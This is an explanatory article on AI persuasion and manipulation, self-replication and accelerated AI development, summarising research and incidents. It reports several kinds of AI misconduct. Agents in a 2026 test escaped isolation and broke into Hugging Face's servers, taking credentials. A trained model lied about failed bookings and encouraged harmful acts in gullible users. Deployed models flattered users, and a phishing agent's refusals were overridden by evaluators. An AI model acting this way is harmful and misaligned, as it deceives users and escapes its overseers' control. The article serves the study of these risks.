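# AI systems that manipulate people, copy themselves or speed up their own development

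## The three abilities and why they are considered together

Much of the discussion of AI danger concerns what people do with AI systems, such as committing fraud, creating malware or getting help with weapons. Three abilities raise a further worry because they weaken people's control over the system itself. An AI system could change what people believe and do by exploiting their psychology. It could copy itself to computers that its developer does not control. It could also speed up the development of its own successors. A criminal or a government could use any of these abilities, but they could also lead to harm that nobody intended.

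### Weights, compute, inference and agents

These systems are general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Each is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. A number called a *weight* sets the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm feeds the network a vast collection of text and other data and adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The model's skills come from this training rather than from hand-written code, and they are stored in the weights in a form that even the developer understands poorly.

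*Compute* is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train or run a model. Training needs an enormous amount. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Inference*, running a finished model to produce output, is much cheaper. RAND used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

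The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage. Downloading that much data is conspicuous, but the weights fit on a few ordinary hard drives and can be copied exactly, like any other file, leaving the original in place. Running the copy is harder. Every token takes billions of multiplications, so the weights have to sit in the fast memory of expensive chips, which someone has to own or rent. But whoever holds the weights doesn't have to collect training data or pay for training. According to RAND's analysis, they need only compute for inference and the architecture, which is the design that specifies how the weights fit together. A skilled person might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

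On its own, a model only turns input into output. It becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools and lets it work through many steps. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. An ordinary program, called the scaffolding, connects the model to its tools. If the task is to summarise a file, the scaffolding sends the model a description of the goal and the available actions. The model writes out an action, such as a command that prints the file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer. Because the model and the scaffolding exchange only text, they can run on different continents. In this study, the agents acted on the researchers' machines while the weights of GPT-4 and Claude stayed with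 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### One example of each ability

Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents twelve tasks, and a small version of each of the three abilities turns up among them.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by getting around a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or hiding the aim. Rational persuasion works through evidence and reasons that the person can examine. One agent had to obtain a consenting student's Harvard login by email, and the researchers intercepted whatever it sent. It drafted an invitation to appear at a university event, which praised the recipient's talent and included a link for logging in to confirm. The agent had researched the wrong person, someone with the same name, but its method of flattering the recipient and hiding the real purpose was sound enough.

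*Autonomous replication* means a model setting up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. The task closest to this was to install GPT-J, a freely available model, on a rented Amazon server and check that it could produce text. An agent that can do this with another model's weights could probably do it with its own, if it could access them.

Speeding up AI development means doing the research and engineering that lead to better models. Here the agents had to download LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, and train it further to handle longer texts. This is ordinary work for a machine-learning engineer, but it becomes a safety concern when models do a large part of it on the models that will replace them.

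People who run software normally assume that a program stays where they install it, does what they ask, and changes only when its developer changes it. A program that copies itself breaks the first assumption. Automated research weakens the third, because a company whose models do most of the work on the next model may not understand everything that went into it. Manipulation acts less directly, by influencing the people who keep these assumptions true, such as an engineer who grants access or a reviewer who approves code believing it does only what was requested.

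The abilities can also reinforce one another. Kinniment and colleagues ask what a model might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies outside human control. The copies could earn money to pay for more copies, improve their own scaffolding and possibly train more advanced successors. They could also blackmail and deceive people on a larger scale than any human gang could. But the three abilities may not improve together, so each needs to be measured separately. A model could be very persuasive but unable to administer a server, and a model that does excellent AI research may have no way to copy itself onto outside computers.

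Surveys of AI risk usually sort the material differently. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classifies it by cause. Persuasive AI used for propaganda falls under malicious use, leaked or stolen models under organisational failure, and deception by the system itself under "rogue AIs". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 experts, also puts manipulation under malicious use. It lists loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, under malfunctions. Sorting by cause helps in deciding who should act, but it scatters a single ability over several chapters, even though the skill that lets a model set up a server is the same whether the model uses it because of a thief, a careless laboratory or its own faulty goals.

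### Four events that people call "escape"

News reports and even technical discussions use words like "escape" and "leak" for events that differ in who acts and what the developer can do afterwards.

| Event | Who copies the weights | What the developer can still shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | People without permission, such as spies, criminals or employees | Only its own copies |
| Self-exfiltration | The model itself, acting as an agent | Only its own copies |
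| Break-in by an agent | Nobody | The whole model, once someone notices |
| Open-weight release | Anyone, with the developer's permission | Only its own copies |

*Exfiltration* is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the developer's systems, whether by people or by the model itself. People have already done it. RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once and perhaps twice, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A model that copied itself out (*self-exfiltration*) would have no operator and would have to find its own hardware, whereas a thief has a use in mind for the model and has to supply the hardware.

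A break-in by an agent is easy to mistake for self-exfiltration, as the best-known incident of 2026 shows. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the isolation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the test. No human had directed them to do so. They took credentials and some private data, but OpenAI reports no copying of the model's weights. That made the aftermath far simpler, because OpenAI still controlled the internal prototype involved and could deactivate it, encrypt it and bar its own researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026).

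An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has no such switch. The developer cannot recall the model after release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that its safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run it where nobody monitors its use. RAND concludes that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies. An agent built on an open-weight model would not need to exfiltrate anything to replicate, because its weights are already on a public server.

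### Capability and propensity

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone tells it to try. *Propensity* is how often it does something under given conditions, especially when nobody has told it to.

Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure capability alone, so they overrode refusals that a study of propensity would have counted as findings. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often declined parts of their tasks. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the agent usually continued. In the phishing run, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions.

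Capability and propensity measurements go wrong in different ways. A capability test shows the minimum a model can do, because the same weights with better scaffolding or some further training may do more, as Kinniment and colleagues warn about their own results. A propensity figure depends on both the model and its surroundings, and it can change greatly when the surroundings change. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on the same set of hacking problems. Giving the model the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. A claim that a certain model "hacks its way out" therefore means little without a description of the set-up.

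Agents in the same set-up can also behave differently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers whom OpenAI allowed onto its premises, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated over a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes other agents that came across the board and declined to take part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low rate of such behaviour in a test may not carry over.

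A catastrophe that no human intends requires an AI system with both a dangerous capability and some propensity to use it. If a criminal steals the system's weights, however, capability is nearly all that matters, because the criminal supplies the intention and can train the system not to refuse.

### Where the concerns came from

The worry about self-improvement is the oldest of the three. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He meant this only partly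 as a warning, since he also held that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because it does not establish how much better each new machine would be or how soon it would arrive. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow down even as the designers become cleverer. Later writers have modelled this possibility mathematically.

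By the early 2000s people were arguing about whether a powerful AI could talk its way out of confinement if it ran on sealed hardware and could only exchange text with its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought it could, and in 2002 he tried to show this by playing the AI against volunteers who were sure they would refuse to release it. The volunteer, or gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse throughout, for any reason or none. The player in the AI's role could not offer real money or make real threats, and only a voluntary release counted as a win. Over the years Yudkowsky and another player, Justin Corwin, won many of these games and lost some, according to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*. How they won is unknown, because Yudkowsky's rules kept the conversations secret. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence",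 which seems right. The games suggest that some confident people overrate their resistance to a determined human, but they don't measure what a machine could do.

Replication got its definition in 2023, from Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system is capable of *autonomous replication and adaptation*, in their sense, to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

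- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into access to more compute;
- set itself up on further machines, weights and scaffolding included, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The researchers chose not to list getting the weights out of the developer's systems, because they wanted a standard that would still be informative after a leak or theft, when the model might already have access to its weights.

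Kinniment and colleagues also chose tasks that were easier than real replication. An agent able to spread in the wild should have completed most or all of the twelve tasks, so failure was fairly good evidence that an agent lacked the ability, though success would have been much weaker evidence that it had it. The four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers judged them far from capable of autonomous replication, but would not say the same of the next generation of models.

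Over the next three years, systems went from such exercises to copying themselves without human help in experiments, as *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports, and then to breaking into another company's live servers. Experts have had trouble keeping up. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. By August, OpenAI was writing that its models were reaching a level "that could allow for real loss of control".

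## How a conversation with an AI changes beliefs and behaviour

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Changing someone's mind is not harmful in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. This includes both a doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a drug and a salesman who invents a deadline.

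The doctor is using rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the patient thinks it over. The salesman is manipulating his customer, because the false deadline bypasses that kind of thinking. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, as the invented deadline does. A salesman who keeps hinting that the neighbours will look down on his customer may be manipulating him without saying anything false. *Coercion* takes options away by force and doesn't need to affect the person's reasoning.

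Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Any attempt to manipulate someone causes *process harm*, even if it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide by reasoning. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. Using made-up statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting causes process harm but has a good outcome. Researchers can look for process harm by reading transcripts, but to find outcome harm they have to measure people's beliefs or behaviour before and after the conversation.

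A change in opinion doesn't show which kind of influence caused it. Most of the experiments below measure persuasion in the broad sense, so judging how much of it was manipulation takes further evidence, such as a check of the model's claims.

### What makes a model persuasive

The most detailed evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and rated their agreement again. Across all conditions, the final ratings averaged 9.4 points higher than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This is a difference in average ratings and doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

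**Dialogue.** A chatbot can respond to the objections a person raises, while a leaflet can only address those its writer anticipated. To test whether this matters, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from length, since the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

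**Density of factual claims.** A longer list of facts might persuade because each fact adds a little, or because one of them matters to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare request to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners regard highly did worse than the bare request: moral reframing, which puts the case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. When the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effect across all conditions.

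**Training for persuasiveness.** The researchers tried two ways of training finished models further to make them more persuasive. Training them to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations gave no significant gain. Selecting replies worked better. For this, the researchers trained a second model on some 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for two open-weight models from Meta, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models. The smaller Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to 9, level with the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024, so someone who wants a persuasive model doesn't need access to a leading laboratory's best system.

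**Model size.** Ten times more training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion. If persuasion improved with scale as other skills have, whoever owned the most compute would have the most persuasive model. But among the commercial models, each of which had different further training, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. The models tested were all available by May 2025, so the estimate for larger ones is an extrapolation.

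The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make 22 claims per conversation. About 30% of those claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

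The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the link between persuasion and inaccuracy is that a model pushed to give more and more facts runs out of true ones. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because training on the persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 points without reducing persuasion. Still, someone who changes their mind after hearing 22 claims, seven of them wrong, has not really weighed the evidence, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them.

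### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Many people's main fear about AI persuasion is that a model will study someone's personality and tailor its words to it. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found some support for this. They asked GPT-3 for one iPhone advertisement aimed at "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants said which they found more persuasive and took a personality test, and the more extraverted ones tended to favour the extraverted advertisement. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, 30 of 33 tests pointed in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In the most realistic sub-study, ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for a weekend in Rome to suit each participant's most marked trait. People who saw it first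 were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than people who first saw a generic version, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same method had no significant effect when the advertisement was for trainers.

Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, got an average gain of 0.43 points out of 100 from personalisation, and never more than 1 point. They tried three methods, ranging from telling the model the participant's opinion and the reasons for it to training the model on data that included age, ideology and party.

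Much of the gap probably comes from what each group measured. Matz and colleagues asked how persuasive an advertisement seemed and how much people would pay, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether opinions moved. People can find a message persuasive without changing their minds. When Matz and colleagues showed each participant only one version of a message, the matched versions still got higher ratings, but willingness to pay did not rise significantly. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also found that personality-matched political advertisements did better, but they too measured how persuasive the advertisements seemed to people.

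The comparisons differ as well. Most of the tests by Matz and colleagues compared a message matched to the reader with messages written for other types of people, so part of the effect may come from the wrong message putting people off. The medium could matter too. There is only one chance to fit a short advertisement to its reader, but in a conversation people explain what they think, so a profile supplied in advance may add little.

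The smaller effect is the better guide to political conversations, but the larger one may be the better guide to advertising. Neither study tested a model that remembers months of a user's private conversations. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, had found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic data, but they expected later experiments to find one.

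### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately in nine experiments with 10,101 participants. The experiments covered public policy, personal finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Participants gave a starting position from 0 to 100 and then went at random into one of three groups:

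- In the *steered* group, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques.
- In the *unsteered* group, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.
- The control group had no AI and read six cards that also favoured one side.

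The participants who talked to the model had at least five exchanges with it. Everyone then gave a final position and made two decisions that appeared to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they had earlier divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and could now ask to see an adviser and stake bonus money on their choice. In the health experiments, they had earlier chosen between two food supplements, and could now ask for advice and give up bonus money for a trial supply. The researchers told participants afterwards that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

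The percentages below are calculated from the published counts. A view counts as "strengthened" if the person began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counts as "reversed" if it crossed the midpoint to the favoured side. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Steered AI | Unsteered AI | Cards |
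|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 56%* | 55%* | 47% |
| Policy: view reversed | 49%* | 46%* | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40%* | 39%* | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: view strengthened | 49%* | 42%* | 17% |
| Finance: view reversed | 65%* | 62%* | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 62%* | 60%* | 52% |
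| Health: view strengthened | 59% | 50%* | 58% |
| Health: view reversed | 55%* | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI changed beliefs more than behaviour, and it did best in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking through an unfamiliar investment may engage people more than reading cards about it. In health, the unsteered model strengthened fewer views than the cards did. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually convincing, while participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training makes it cautious about medical topics. Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that passes such a test in Britain may have different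 effects in India.

The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the steered model's replies and 8.8% of the unsteered model's. A hidden goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulation, even without instructions to manipulate. Although the steered model's replies contained cues more than three times as often, no outcome in the policy experiments differed significantly between the steered and unsteered groups.

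Several things could explain this. Some cues may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's side, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when the listener is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. The count is also rough, because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on hard ones.

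The simplest explanation is that most of the effect came from the model arguing one side in conversation. Both versions of the model did this, so the cues could add little. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar result from a smaller trial. AI agents with a hidden aim shifted the preferences of 233 participants towards harmful options, and giving the agents a set of established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm. A developer who trains a model to avoid obvious pressure tactics may therefore reduce process harm without making the model much less able to change minds.

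### Comparison with paid human persuaders

Human persuaders in an online study may not try very hard, which would make an AI look more persuasive by comparison. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by paying human persuaders when they succeeded. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. For each question, a persuader had a secret assignment to push either the right answer or the wrong one.

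People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answers, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 62% for human persuaders. When it argued for the right answers, accuracy rose to 82%, compared with 78% for human persuaders. Overall, quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human.

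Claude's lead began at about 13 points but shrank by roughly a point per question during the quiz. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less inclined to follow Claude afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no significant lead over humans overall, although it was better at misleading people. Results in this field often differ, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in their contexts.

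*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much stronger opponents. On the 100-point scale, AI beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They still lost by 4.1 points after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place.

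The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers limited it to a human length and pace. It had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did only as well as the coached debaters. This is stronger evidence than the 2025 correlations that factual claims matter, because the researchers deliberately changed how much the AI could say, although length and speed changed along with the number of claims. In the 2026 experiments, the AI also used fewer words like "completely" and "totally" than the humans did, which counts against the explanation Liu and colleagues favour, that AI wins by sounding certain.

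Participants were poor at noticing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The AI also had an advantage when real money was involved. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. However, the experiment limited the fundraisers to text, and they normally use their voices and faces.

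### From experiments to ordinary use

In all of these studies, people had agreed to take part in the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and some of this group had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

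Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points. For four in ten users of the covert version, the topic never came up, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. When it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

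These figures allow a rough calculation of how many people a company could move if its chatbot had a million users. For open persuasion:

people moved = users × share who have the conversation × effect

If 5% of the 1,000,000 users have the conversation, open argument moves 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.21 = 10,500 people. Covert persuasion of all users moves about as many, 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000, with a margin of error that runs from 16,000 people moved away from the intended view to 37,000 moved towards it. The covert estimate needs no separate figure for the share reached, because the 1-point average already includes users who never saw the topic.

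The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The 5% is invented for the example.
- Ordinary users respond like paid participants, and nobody argues the other side.
- A survey answer predicts a vote.
- The direction of the argument makes no difference. In fact, open conversation moved opponents of basic income only about half as far as supporters, so a campaign in favour would do worse than the average suggests.
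- The effect lasts until it matters.

The last assumption is the weakest. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If the basic-income effect faded at the same rate, about 1,500 of the 10,500 people would still hold the new view. That could decide a very close vote, but it is far from controlling opinion on a mass scale.

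Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for a chatbot that has a restrained instruction and discusses a single topic. They acknowledge that a company might have a larger effect if it trained its model to persuade or slanted the sources the model draws on.

### What the experiments cannot show

Eight weeks of occasional remarks is still little exposure compared with years of daily conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset that follows 770 Italians through four rounds of conversations with AI, is a step towards studying repeated exposure. Researchers also cannot ethically try to do lasting damage to participants, so evidence of serious harm over months has to come from elsewhere. Nobody followed up the participants in the experiments by Akbulut, Liu and Matz and their colleagues, so it is unknown how long the changes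 lasted.

In all of these experiments, a person decided which side the model would argue for. The results therefore measure capability and, to some extent, a model's propensity to manipulate once it has a goal. They don't show whether a model would adopt such a goal by itself.

A model with aims of its own might also use persuasion differently than a campaign does. A campaign needs to persuade thousands of people, so the average effect is a fair guide to its chances. A model seeking more access to a company's systems might need to persuade only one employee, and it could look for the most receptive one.

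## When talking to a model is itself a risk

In the persuasion experiments, a researcher told the model which side to take. A model can also learn to exploit people without being told to. Developers often make chatbots pleasant to use by rewarding responses that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of manipulative responses.

### What training on approval rewards

Developers finish training a chatbot with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some of the scores can come from users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a reply. These ratings cost the company nothing and measure customer satisfaction, which it cares about.

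A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply when they read it, not whether the reply was true or whether the person was better off a month later. People mostly like replies that are true and good for them, but when they prefer one that isn't, training favours it. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it. If slightly flattering replies score slightly better, training makes them more common, and the next round starts from a more flattering model.

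Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. They trained the Meta model on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

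In one set-up, the user wanted to book a flight but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to put the user off the trip by asking about the weather in New York. In another, the model acted as a therapist to users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them because they rewarded encouragement.

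Most real people would not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers tried making only 2% of the simulated users gullible. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and sound advice to nearly everyone else. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each group the response it likes earns all 100. Training therefore strengthens the model's response to any clue that separates the groups. In the experiment, the clue was a short description of the user's character, and the result held even when the description didn't mention gullibility.

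Such a model is hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with users of whom 2% were gullible. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, did little to stop the harmful advice, though it improved the test scores. Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some set-ups, but in the booking task it replaced the lies with more of the subtle discouragement. When the researchers had the trained therapist model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer checking it for signs of bad intent would have seen what looked like concern for the user.

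No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation were unrealistic. Their experiments show how training on exploitable ratings affects a model, but not how many people give such ratings.

### Flattery in deployed models

A real product went wrong in a similar way in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Telling people what they want to hear is usually called *sycophancy*.

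The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. That fits the mechanism Williams and colleagues studied, but because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the trial users' reaction, and later said this was "the wrong call".

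Flattery extended beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from seven developers endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

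In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. After eight turns, those who had used the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants were assigned to a model at random, so the experiment demonstrates an effect of flattery, though it measured intentions and not whether anyone apologised. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

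*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ratings from real users. The study used a language model to flag conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Among rated conversations, the flagged ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, but a company would train on their ratings.

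Developers can reduce flattery when they look for it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. It reports sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also twice as likely to flatter people who pushed back. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems that included such pushback. On a deliberately hard test of relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, although other changes between the two models may have helped.

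Anthropic's 9% is not comparable to the 51% from the Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues chose cases where the user was in the wrong, while Anthropic counted ordinary requests for advice and used one of its own models as the grader.

### Harm in prolonged use

Few controlled studies follow people for more than one conversation. The largest trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to give some participants a warm companion that claimed to have feelings and experiences, and others a cold, formal chatbot.

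The warmer versions made people more attached. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and people became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Warmth had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A company that trains on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much people want warmth from a chatbot they use every day.

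A trial by MIT and OpenAI doesn't establish that heavy chatbot use makes people lonely, although it is often cited as evidence of this. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. There was also no comparison group without a chatbot. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

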